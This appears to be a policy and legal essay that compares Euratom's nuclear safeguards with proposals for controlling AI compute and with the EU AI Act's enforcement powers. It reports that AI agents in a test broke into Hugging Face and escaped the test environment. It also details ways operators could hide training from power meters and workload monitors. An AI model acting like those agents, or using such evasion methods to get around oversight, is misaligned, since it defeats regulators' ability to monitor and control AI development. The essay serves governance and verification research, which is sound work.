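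An inspectorate with access to everything would have threatened this plan. Monnet wanted all members to renounce nuclear weapons for good. The American ambassador in Paris, Douglas Dillon, warned Washington that France would almost certainly refuse and that any sign of American support for the idea would cause an uproar. The Americans officially left the issue to the Europeans.

In spring 1956 Spaak proposed a compromise. No member would test a bomb for five years, and after that Euratom would vote on whether members could make weapons. The French government said it could accept a moratorium as a basis for discussion, but interpreted the moratorium very narrowly. In July it assured parliament that Euratom would not interfere with the weapons programme. France could not have a bomb ready for several years anyway, so a promise not to test one would have restricted it little.

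West Germany objected that its plants would be open to inspection, while France could keep inspectors out of a plant by labelling it military. The Germans also feared that France would learn about their technology through Euratom while keeping French technology secret, and that the other members would indirectly help to pay for the French bomb. They asked for military and civil activities to be inspected in the same way.

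France did not give way, and the Suez crisis made it more determined. Adenauer softened his demand at the November meeting, and in January 1957 he accepted that inspections would not cover facilities for national defence. France tested its first nuclear bomb in 1960, as *Nuclear Policy in the EU from a Legal and Institutional Point-of-View* recounts.

The result is the defence exemption in Article 84. Safeguards do not cover material that is undergoing special processing for defence, or that is then kept at a military establishment under an operational plan. The exemption depends on what is currently happening to the material, so plutonium in a French civil store is subject to Euratom inspection even though France could later use it for weapons. But France decides when material enters the military programme, and from then on the inspectors can no longer track it.

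### The Jason reactor

Nearly fifty years later, the Court of Justice held that the exclusion of defence applied to more than safeguards. The case, *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-61/03), concerned Jason, a small reactor that the Royal Navy had used at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich to train staff for its nuclear submarines. When the United Kingdom dismantled the reactor, it did not send the Commission data about its plans for the radioactive waste. Article 37 requires such data so that the Commission can assess whether waste might contaminate another member state.

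The Commission had a good textual argument. Article 37 is in the treaty's health chapter, while the defence exemption in Article 84 applies only to safeguards. The drafters would not have needed that exemption if they had wanted to exclude defence from the whole treaty.

In April 2005 the Court ruled for the United Kingdom. It held that no part of the Euratom Treaty applies to military uses of nuclear energy, so Article 37 did not apply to the reactor. The judges reasoned that a treaty meant to cover military activities would have contained general rules to protect the states' defence interests, and this one has none. They added that the Community might be able to protect public health from military nuclear activities under its general treaty.

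Advocate General Leendert Geelhoed, who advised the Court, had favoured a narrower exclusion that depended on whether a particular rule would harm a state's defence interests. His approach would have required a judge to examine each case. A government would have had a strong argument for keeping a submarine's design secret, but a weaker one for withholding data about waste from a closed training reactor.

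The Court's reading is simpler to apply and gives governments more freedom. It also makes the outcome depend on whether an activity is civil or military, although the waste may pose the same health risk in either case.

### German objections to Community ownership

France wanted Euratom to own nuclear materials permanently. West Germany opposed this, seeing it as French-style state planning and a way to control German industry. German companies worried about both legitimate inspections and industrial espionage.

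The Spaak Report proposed a compromise in which Euratom would buy and sell all fissile material but lease it to users. West Germany had no known uranium deposits and feared unfair treatment if supplies ran short, so the report also proposed letting users buy abroad when Euratom could not meet their demand.

The Americans preferred ownership because they thought it would make safeguards more reliable. Dulles told Strauss that controls need not destroy free enterprise and that there was no reason for Euratom to be socialistic.

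After much hesitation, Adenauer gave in on Community ownership at the February 1957 meeting of heads of government. In return, member states and companies obtained the unlimited right of use in Article 87. This compromise helps explain why Community ownership has mattered little in practice.

### Other powers the governments kept

The governments accepted strong common powers over safeguards but kept more control in other fields. For health protection, the Community could set basic standards, but each state had to turn them into national law. The Community adopted the standards in early 1959, and Mathijsen reports that by June 1961 only Germany had turned them into national law. The Commission could take a slow government to court, but it could not issue the rules itself.

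Euratom's power over research was similarly limited. It had its own programme and budget, but no direct legal means of making a state change a national programme, so it could mainly offer money. Even Euratom's own research depended on national decisions. The Commission agreed with Italy in July 1959 to take over a research centre at Ispra, then had to wait a year for the Italian parliament to ratify the agreement.

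The states also kept the means of enforcing safeguards and a say in choosing any administrator. Skogmar describes long disputes over ownership, supply and military inspections, but none over the sanctions in Article 83. One possible reason is that the governments had kept a veto over the most intrusive of these sanctions.

### Necessary and helpful conditions

All six conditions were present in 1957, so the treaty's signing cannot show which of them mattered. Two failures from the same years help to separate them. France rejected the European Defence Community even though it had American support, the Coal and Steel model and the aim of controlling German rearmament. Britain decided not to join Euratom, although it too worried about energy imports and had a largely state-run nuclear industry. The conditions present in each case were therefore not enough, though they may have been necessary.

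If a government with a veto threatened to reject the treaty without a particular term, that is stronger evidence that the term was necessary. By this test, the defence exemption was almost certainly necessary. French leaders said repeatedly that their parliament would not ratify a treaty that ended the nuclear weapons programme, and the threat was credible because that parliament had rejected the European Defence Community in 1954. Even the United States, which opposed French nuclear weapons, did not insist that the treaty end the programme.

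Germany probably would not have accepted unequal inspections without Euratom's link to the Common Market. Adenauer had other reasons to support Euratom, but he conceded the military exemption to save the wider negotiations. Without the Common Market, the result might have been a weaker Euratom or separate agreements with the United States.

The six governments would probably not have accepted such strict controls without demands from foreign suppliers. West Germany would have preferred a freer market, but the countries selling uranium wanted guarantees about its use. These demands are hard to separate from concern about West Germany, which was one of the main reasons the United States preferred a European organisation to a series of bilateral agreements. If the United States had trusted all six states equally, it might have been content with its own inspectors.

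The energy shortage, the small nuclear industry and the Coal and Steel precedent seem to have been helpful rather than necessary. Fear of a shortage gave governments a reason to hurry and to seek foreign help. The small industry meant fewer companies to compensate or persuade, and the precedent gave the drafters something to build on. The governments might have accepted similar controls without one of these conditions, though perhaps later or in a looser form.

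A single negotiation is limited evidence for these judgements. Politicians exaggerate what they cannot accept. Adenauer, for example, eventually conceded both Community ownership and unequal inspections. Nobody can test how the 1956 talks would have gone without Suez or without the Common Market. The evidence is strongest for the terms that governments openly fought over, and weakest for the power to place a company under administration.

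## Whether compute can be controlled as nuclear material is

Euratom's methods would work for AI only if compute is enough like nuclear material. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, on the grounds that the amount of compute largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences the yield of a nuclear weapon.

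The word "compute" covers both chips and the operations they perform, and people who want to control it usually worry about the models it is used to produce. An inspector would have to treat chips, operations and models differently.

- Chips are objects. Each has an identity and can be in only one place at a time.
- Operations are a flow. Once a chip has performed them, nothing remains for an inspector to count.
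- Model weights, the parameters that training sets, are information. Copying them leaves the original unchanged.

| Question | Nuclear material | Chips | Operations | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an inspector count it? | Yes, by counting, weighing and sampling | Yes, one by one | Only indirectly, while the chips are running | An inspector can identify a file but not count its copies |
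| Do a few suppliers control it? | Partly: few can enrich uranium, many can mine it | Yes | Yes, if they control the chips | No |
| Can inspectors find hidden stocks? | Sometimes, from radiation or particles | Large sites yes, small ones rarely | There is no stock to find | No |
| Does quantity track danger? | Closely, for a given material | Roughly | Roughly, and less as methods improve | No |
| Can someone use it from far away? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
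| Can someone copy it? | No | Only with an advanced factory | Anyone with chips can repeat them | Yes, at almost no cost |

Nuclear accounting suits chips well, operations less well and weights hardly at all.

### Counting chips

Inspectors can count chips individually, as they can fuel assemblies, so there is no weighing error. If a data centre's records list 100,000 chips and an inspector finds 99,990, ten are missing.

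An empty casing with the right serial number would pass a visual count, so the inspector would also need an electronic test. A chip could hold a secret key and use it to sign a random number that the inspector sends, which a dummy without the key could not do.

A registry could follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this feasible because so few companies make the essential parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. Uranium proved too plentiful for Euratom's Supply Agency to control the market as planned. Advanced chips are a better candidate for supply control,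 at least until more companies learn to make them.

A location check between inspections could show whether a chip had moved. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the response. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within one millisecond is at most 150 km from the server. The check could reveal that a chip registered in Frankfurt had left Europe, but it cannot show which building the chip is in.

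### Finding chips that nobody declared

A registry of new chips would not include those that companies had already bought and failed to declare. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest but might leave about a million unaccounted for.

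Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program that classified buildings from images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 NVIDIA H100 AI chips. A site with 1,000 of these chips uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

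If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and sustains 40% of it, 10,000 chips would complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days, and 1,000 chips in about 290 days. A site near the limit of satellite detection could therefore train a model large enough to fall under the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk.

Electricity records may help find rogue data centres, but a steady demand of 10 megawatts could also come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves because rogue data centres appear difficult to detect. But tracking works best for chips already in the registry.

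Hidden material is a problem for nuclear inspectors too, as Iraq showed, but they can test environmental samples for particles of uranium or plutonium. A data centre gives off mostly heat, which looks the same whatever its computers are doing.

### Seals, cameras and licences

Nuclear inspectors use equipment to monitor plants while they are away. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals in use worldwide.

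A data centre could have similar equipment. A seal on a server cabinet would show whether someone had opened it to remove chips or bypass a sensor. A camera could record hardware entering and leaving. Taking the physical inventory would mean counting the chips and testing their keys.

In a uranium store, an unbroken seal is good evidence that nobody has used the material. But a sealed chip can still run any program, and the cabinet looks the same on camera whether the chips inside are answering customers' queries or training a dangerous model. Inspectors therefore also need to know what the chips are running.

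Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, describe three technical ways to find out:

- Security features inside the chips could log their work.
- Network taps could intercept the data that chips exchange, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work.
- Separate sensors could measure power use and other physical signals.

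Logs inside the chip could contain the most detail, but inspectors would have to trust hardware that someone else designed and the operator controls. Network taps and sensors could be added to existing data centres. According to Baker and colleagues, an operator could probably get around all three until engineers solve several open problems, including how to analyse the network data and build tamper-proof server enclosures. Meanwhile, inspectors could interview staff and protect whistleblowers without any new technology.

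Chips could also be designed to limit their own use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters on the chip that would count clock cycles or another sign of activity. Under a related proposal called offline licensing, a chip would stop working when its licence ran out, and only the authority could issue a new one. The authority could refuse a licence without sending anyone into the building, and the effect would be much the same as withdrawing nuclear material, Euratom's harshest sanction.

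This power would be dangerous if the authority abused it or someone stole the authority's keys. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. The technology is also immature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the framework for FlexHEG, one of the most ambitious proposals, as still in an early design stage.

### Accounting for a year of computing

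An authority could try to keep accounts of operations as well as chips:

operations unaccounted for = measured operations − declared operations

Suppose a company has 100,000 of the chips described above. In a year of about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, they perform:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP

If 1% of this compute is unaccounted for, the gap is 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which could hide a training run above the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

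At ANF Lingen's fuel factory in 1990, the books and the measured stock differed by about 0.1%. The same difference here would be 1.26 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighth of the threshold. Accounts that accurate would be good enough for this company, but not for one with a million chips, where 0.1% would again exceed the threshold.

Euratom's reporting schedule is harder to copy. All 100,000 chips together could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 69 hours. Monthly reports and yearly inventories would come after the model existed, so an AI inspectorate would need to measure compute use continuously.

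Inspectors also could not repeat a measurement of compute. The operator of Dounreay could wash out its plant and measure the uranium again, but nobody can measure the operations that a chip has already performed. If the meter failed, the inspectors would have only the operator's records and data from any other sensors.

### Why a power meter is not enough

Every operation uses energy, and inspectors can measure electricity use with a meter that the operator does not control. But the number of operations is hard to infer from electricity use because the energy per operation varies a great deal. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an NVIDIA A100 chip. The energy used depended mostly on the number format, but also on the numbers being processed.

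Even within one common 16-bit format, the cost ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. An operator can exploit this by doing the declared work on numbers that need little energy, claiming that it needed more, and using the difference for hidden work. The energy available limits the hidden work to:

hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + uncertainty in background energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

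The researchers expressed the result as a share of the most work the chip could do in the declared number format. With declared work at 42% of that capacity and hidden work using as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation, the first part of the share is 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51, or about 0.90. Uncertainty about background energy adds about 0.26. The meter therefore cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity. The share can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster number format.

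An operator might not be able to achieve this worst case. But when Kimpson and colleagues tried the method on a real chip, they hid work equal to up to 41% of the chip's capacity without using more energy than a run with no hidden work.

Inspectors could reduce the limit from 1.16 to 0.34 by repeating the declared work on their own chips to measure how much energy it needs. They would also have to know the speed at which the operator's chip ran, and no method for checking that is ready for use. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's background power reduce the limit to 0.059.

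If this last figure held for all 100,000 chips in the example, hidden work could still reach about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, 19 times the AI Act's threshold. The experiments used individual A100 chips, so the figure may not hold for a whole data centre. But they suggest that a power meter alone would fall far short of ANF Lingen's 0.1%.

### Repeating samples of the declared work

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer would save the model's weights at regular intervals during training and record the data and code used. Inspectors would choose an interval at random, rerun the training from the weights saved at its start, and compare the result with the weights saved at its end.

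Inspectors would not need to repeat much of the computation. If 5% of the intervals were false and the inspectors chose 60 at random, the chance of missing every false one would be about 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The comparison must allow for tiny differences, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines. An operator might exploit that allowance, and Baker and colleagues list testing for data and code designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem. The inspectors would also need their own secure computers so that nobody could steal the developer's model.

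This method can confirm that the declared run took place but cannot rule out other activity, so the accounts still have to cover the rest of the chips' time.

Repeated calculations complicate those accounts. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. Recalculating all of them raises the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token to about eight, although the model is the same. An operator could falsely claim to have recalculated results and use the extra operations for something else. The authority would have to specify which operations count, much as Euratom specifies how operators report losses and changes in nuclear material.

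### Telling training from inference

Inference is the use of a finished model to produce answers. Data passes through the model once for each fragment of the answer. In training, the chips also calculate how to change each parameter and then update it, which leaves a recognisable pattern in their power use. Inspectors could therefore look for signs of training in a data centre whose operator has declared only inference.

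*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program that detects training from nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including temperature, power and memory use. In 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, the program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Its accuracy was only 43% to 87% on the most difficult disguises when they were new to it. The method also assumes that the operator cannot falsify the readings.

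An external probe avoids that assumption. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 and identified the type of work with 97% accuracy. The most successful way to disguise training was to train only a small set of added parameters and mix this with inference. The 95% confidence interval for how often their program caught this was 48% to 88%. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during each update raised the interval to 98% to 100%. Disguising the training also made it 28% to 69% slower than ordinary training of the whole model.

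Both methods look for signs of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current an H200 GPU drew during permitted work and flagged any current that differed. This is closer to how Euratom checks that nuclear material is used as declared. The method detected all 188 periods of training hidden in declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

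One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably. But if the rate were the same for every chip, a data centre with 100,000 of them would produce over 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before investigating. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which needs to be explained but does not prove a violation.

The initial recordings are a weak point, because an operator could secretly train a model while inspectors make them. In one test, adding training to about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm level was enough to hide another training run completely. Inspectors would need to supervise the recordings. They would also need to test the monitor regularly with training that is hard to distinguish from the permitted work, because a lack of alarms could mean either that the operator is complying or that the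 monitor is missing the training.

A large training run may also be detectable from outside the building through its power use. Thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a power meter for a whole data centre. The simulated meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

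Operators could try to hide training by varying the amount of work in each step. The best disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the meter still detected at least 87% of disguised runs over a day. In small training experiments, this disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. However, other work with a similar rhythm also sets off the alarm, and nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre.

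Judging by these studies, detecting training seems easier than measuring how much compute it uses. An inspectorate might therefore do better to ban undeclared training on registered chips than to rely on finding a gap in the yearly compute total.

### When less compute is enough

For decades, the IAEA has counted 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb, but the compute needed for a dangerous model falls as researchers find better training methods. If it halved every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁵ in just over three years and 10²⁴ in less than seven. At that point, 1,000 chips could train it in a month, and satellites would probably not detect them.

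An authority could lower its threshold as methods improve. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². At the speed assumed earlier, just 16 chips could reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days. Such a treaty would affect many universities and small companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

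If the number of chips needed for a dangerous run falls from 100,000 to 100, inspectors can still watch registered chips, but hidden sites become much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

Better methods also help the companies with the most chips, so new capabilities will often appear first in very large training runs. Controlling those runs could give governments time to prepare before others can train similar models cheaply. This is a good argument for using compute controls to delay the spread of new capabilities, but not for expecting them to stop it permanently.

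Some models may be dangerous even if they took little compute to train. A specialised model for designing biological molecules, for example, could be far smaller than a general chatbot. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which gives the small model some of the large one's abilities with much less compute. Compute accounting does not work well for such models, so governments would need separate rules for them.

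### Training spread over several sites

A company could rent 1,000 chips from each of ten providers and train one model on all 10,000, and no single provider would see the full size of the run. The sites would need to exchange data over slower connections than those within a single site, but researchers are developing methods that require less communication.

Rahman and Tajdari point out that a defence against customers splitting their training among providers depends on each provider being able to recognise training on its own chips. The authority could then add up each customer's training across providers, much as Euratom's rules add up small exports of nuclear material to the same country.

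Providers would also have to check who their customers are, because customers could hide behind different company names. Uranium has to be in the reactor that uses it, but a developer can use chips in a data centre on another continent. European inspectors could check chips in Europe regardless of who rented them, but could not enter an American data centre just because its customer was European.

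Unregistered chips are the main difficulty. Ten hidden sites with 1,000 chips each would have the same total computing power as one site with 10,000, but each would be much harder to find.

### Compute used after training

A model can often solve harder problems by spending more compute on each answer, for example by trying several approaches and checking them. Limits on training would not cover this extra compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that compute governance focused on training because, for a time, that was where AI systems gained their capabilities.

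The line between training and inference is becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from its successes. Much of the compute goes into the attempts, which look like inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation.

Accounts that cover all operations would avoid part of this problem, because it would not matter whether an operator called its work training or inference. They would also cover a vast amount of ordinary use. Cloud companies already have tools that could help monitor inference, but *Beyond Training* finds that these work less well against capable operators who refuse to cooperate and when people run models on their own hardware. It recommends combining them with hardware and export controls.

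### Copies of a finished model

The weights of a model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, take up about 400 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. If a thief copies them, the developer still has the original, so the material balance that Euratom uses for uranium would show no loss.

Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the file containing a model's parameters and use it to recognise an exact copy later. But changing even one parameter changes the fingerprint, and finding one copy does not show how many others exist.

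Anyone with a copy of this model needs chips to run it, but a single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips would have enough memory. So compute controls could not prevent a small group from using one copy, though they might prevent someone from running a million at once.

### Smuggled chips

Border guards can use radiation detectors to look for nuclear material, but an AI chip in a crate looks much like any other electronics. A smuggler could also move a few chips at a time and assemble them elsewhere.

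The registry would make smuggling chips harder. Inspectors would notice missing chips at the next inventory, a location check could reveal that a chip had crossed a border, and a licensed chip would stop working when its licence expired. But the location and licence checks depend on security features that someone with enough time and skill might disable. Chips sold before the rules began would also be easier to smuggle if nobody had registered them.

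### Harms that compute accounting could catch

Compute accounting would be most useful against a company that secretly trained a very large model in a registered data centre. Counting the chips would show whether any had been removed, monitors could detect undeclared training, and rerunning samples of the recorded computations could expose false records. Compute accounting could also reveal a company that split a large run between several registered providers.

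Hidden sites with tens of thousands of chips would be harder to detect, and smaller ones harder still. Inspectors would depend heavily on sales records, informants and intelligence agencies.

Compute accounting would not stop someone from stealing a model, misusing a published one or training a small but dangerous one. The authority would also have to test models to find out whether correctly declared training runs were safe.

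## The Commission's present powers over AI developers and the legal routes to stronger ones

The Commission can already test some AI models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, the companies that develop these models and put them on the EU market. The AI Office, part of the Commission, does most of this work. Its powers cover the models that companies sell but don't include a system of accounts for the chips used to train them.

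### Information, access, restrictions and fines

Every provider must document its model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission has four powers to enforce these duties.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

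Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a provider's model after consulting a board of national representatives. The Office can do so if the provider's information is insufficient for judging compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, in which case it need not suspect a breach. The Commission may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

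Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores a request faces a fine, so the power is stronger than the word "request" suggests. "Recall" may overstate it, because a company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers but cannot retrieve copies that customers have already downloaded.

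The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, compared with up to €200 million for joining a cartel. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the provider and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. Forgetting a pallet, as ANF Lingen did, would probably have counted as negligence.

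The European Commission calls informal technical dialogue "a first tool of choice" and may use its formal powers if dialogue is not enough. For models on the market before August 2025, the full powers apply only from August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### The procedural rules of July 2026

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out how evaluations and fining procedures work. It entered into force on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

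Besides querying the model, evaluators can demand its weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they use it. Their access may include everything the provider's own employees can do. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. This keeps the tests confidential, but the provider might need those logs to notice someone copying the model.

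The technology industry association CCIA Europe asked for better protection of models and stronger rights of defence in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026). Under the final rules, outside experts must follow security protocols, and a provider can object to an expert who lacks independence. A provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. Its investigative steps restart that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court.

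In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings. It can keep a model off the market if, at first sight, the evidence shows an infringement and there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health.

A company could challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures, because the AI Act's articles on evaluations and fines do not mention it. They only authorise the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements, which should not create a new power. The Commission could cite *Camera Care v Commission* (1980), in which the Court of Justice found an unwritten power to order interim measures in the competition rules of the time. The Court reasoned that a final decision might otherwise come too late to have any effect.

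### From the first requests to the questions of November

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's firm represents providers before the AI Office and he writes from direct experience.

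One group of requests covered safety, security, external testing and the monitoring of models after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the safety requests went to about 10 companies and the copyright requests to 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports more than 30 companies in the copyright group. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies.

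The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which is confusing because a company may decline to answer a simple request when the AI Office investigates an AI system. Article 91 gives model providers no such option, so they had to reply.

The requests followed several incidents with AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. During a test, more than 700 agents running on two OpenAI models worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

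On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. But the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Euratom's inspectors, by contrast, can visit a plant without waiting for a report.

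Some news reports in October already mentioned an investigation, but in November Virkkunen still described investigations as a possible next step. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

### The AI Act and Euratom compared

| | Euratom | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the power | Holding nuclear material | Insufficient information about a model, or a systemic risk |
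| What inspectors examine | Material, plants and records | Models, documents and safeguards |
| Physical entry | Wherever safeguards require it | Premises in the EU, for certain AI systems |
| Sanctions | Warning, loss of benefits, administrator, withdrawal of material | Fines, and restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| The Court's role | Can order a resisted inspection; an appeal suspends a sanction | Reviews decisions and can change fines; an appeal does not suspend a decision unless the Court orders it |

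Under the AI Act, unlike the Euratom Treaty, the Commission can fine a company, and an appeal does not automatically suspend its decision. But the Act has no equivalent of Euratom's administrator, and a company that has to withdraw a model from the market can still use its chips to train another.

A 2026 amendment gave the AI Office powers to inspect certain AI systems, including a new power of physical entry. A system is a product, such as a chatbot, built on a model. The AI Office supervises systems made by the same company or group as the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, among them systems for law enforcement, border management and the courts.

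According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms for as long as the inspection requires. National authorities must help if a company resists, and call the police where appropriate.

If national law requires a judge's permission for entry, the AI Office must apply for it. The judge may check that force would be neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compares an earlier draft of these powers to those in competition law.

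These inspections would be of limited use for controlling compute. They cover only the premises of the inspected company, and a developer may rent its chips in someone else's data centre. The AI Office can also use them only to check whether a system complies with the Act. Since the Act does not require companies to keep accounts of chips or declare each use of them, inspectors would have no declared total to compare with what they found.

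### Models that stay inside the company

Euratom's powers apply wherever someone in the Community holds civil nuclear material, whereas the AI Act's rules for models apply when a company, European or foreign, places a model on the EU market. Under the definitions reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), placing a model on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge.

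A company that trains a model in Frankfurt has not supplied it on the EU market if it keeps the model for its own research or sells it only in the United States. The Act treats a provider's own use in the EU as "putting into service", but this term covers only AI systems, not models.

Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024), likewise excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before release.

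The same recital could support an argument that the Act covers some internal use. It treats a model as placed on the market if the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. It exempts purely internal processes only if they are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that used an unreleased model to run a service for customers might therefore come under the Act. But courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, not as binding rules.

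Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the Commission can learn of a planned model before its release. This duty is hard to apply to a company that never intends to sell the model, because the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market.

The Hugging Face incident made it urgent to settle whether the AI Act covers models that are not yet on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's statement that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Some legal experts respond that the Act covers only models already on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, also reports that lawyers contest the Act's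 reach.

The official's view fits the Act's purpose better than its wording. When an agent escapes from a test, nobody has supplied the model commercially. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but an accidental escape does not fit that description well. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the company would still need to have placed the model on the market.

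The Commission has a much stronger case if the agents ran on a model that the company had already released in Europe. Such a model remains on the market during further testing, and its provider must keep managing the risks. The strength of the case may therefore vary between incidents, so the Commission's question about which models were involved is legally important.

The Court of Justice has not yet decided the point. Even on the Commission's reading, the rules would apply only after something had gone wrong. An authority that wanted to refuse a dangerous training run in advance, as supporters of compute controls propose, could not rely on this part of the Act.

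### Defence and national security

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. The word "exclusively" matters because many systems have both military and civilian customers. If a company sells the same chatbot to an army and to the public, the Act still applies to the chatbot sold to the public.

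The exclusion for military use mentions systems but not models. A general-purpose model with civilian customers therefore remains subject to the rules for models, even if an army also uses it. It is less clear whether those rules cover a model made for a single defence ministry. The ministry's system would be exempt, and the company could argue that supplying the model under a secret contract did not place it on the market. Article 2(3) separately protects the member states' powers over national security.

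Euratom has a similar boundary between civilian and military use, as the Jason case showed, but it is harder to draw for compute because one data centre can run civilian and military jobs on the same day.

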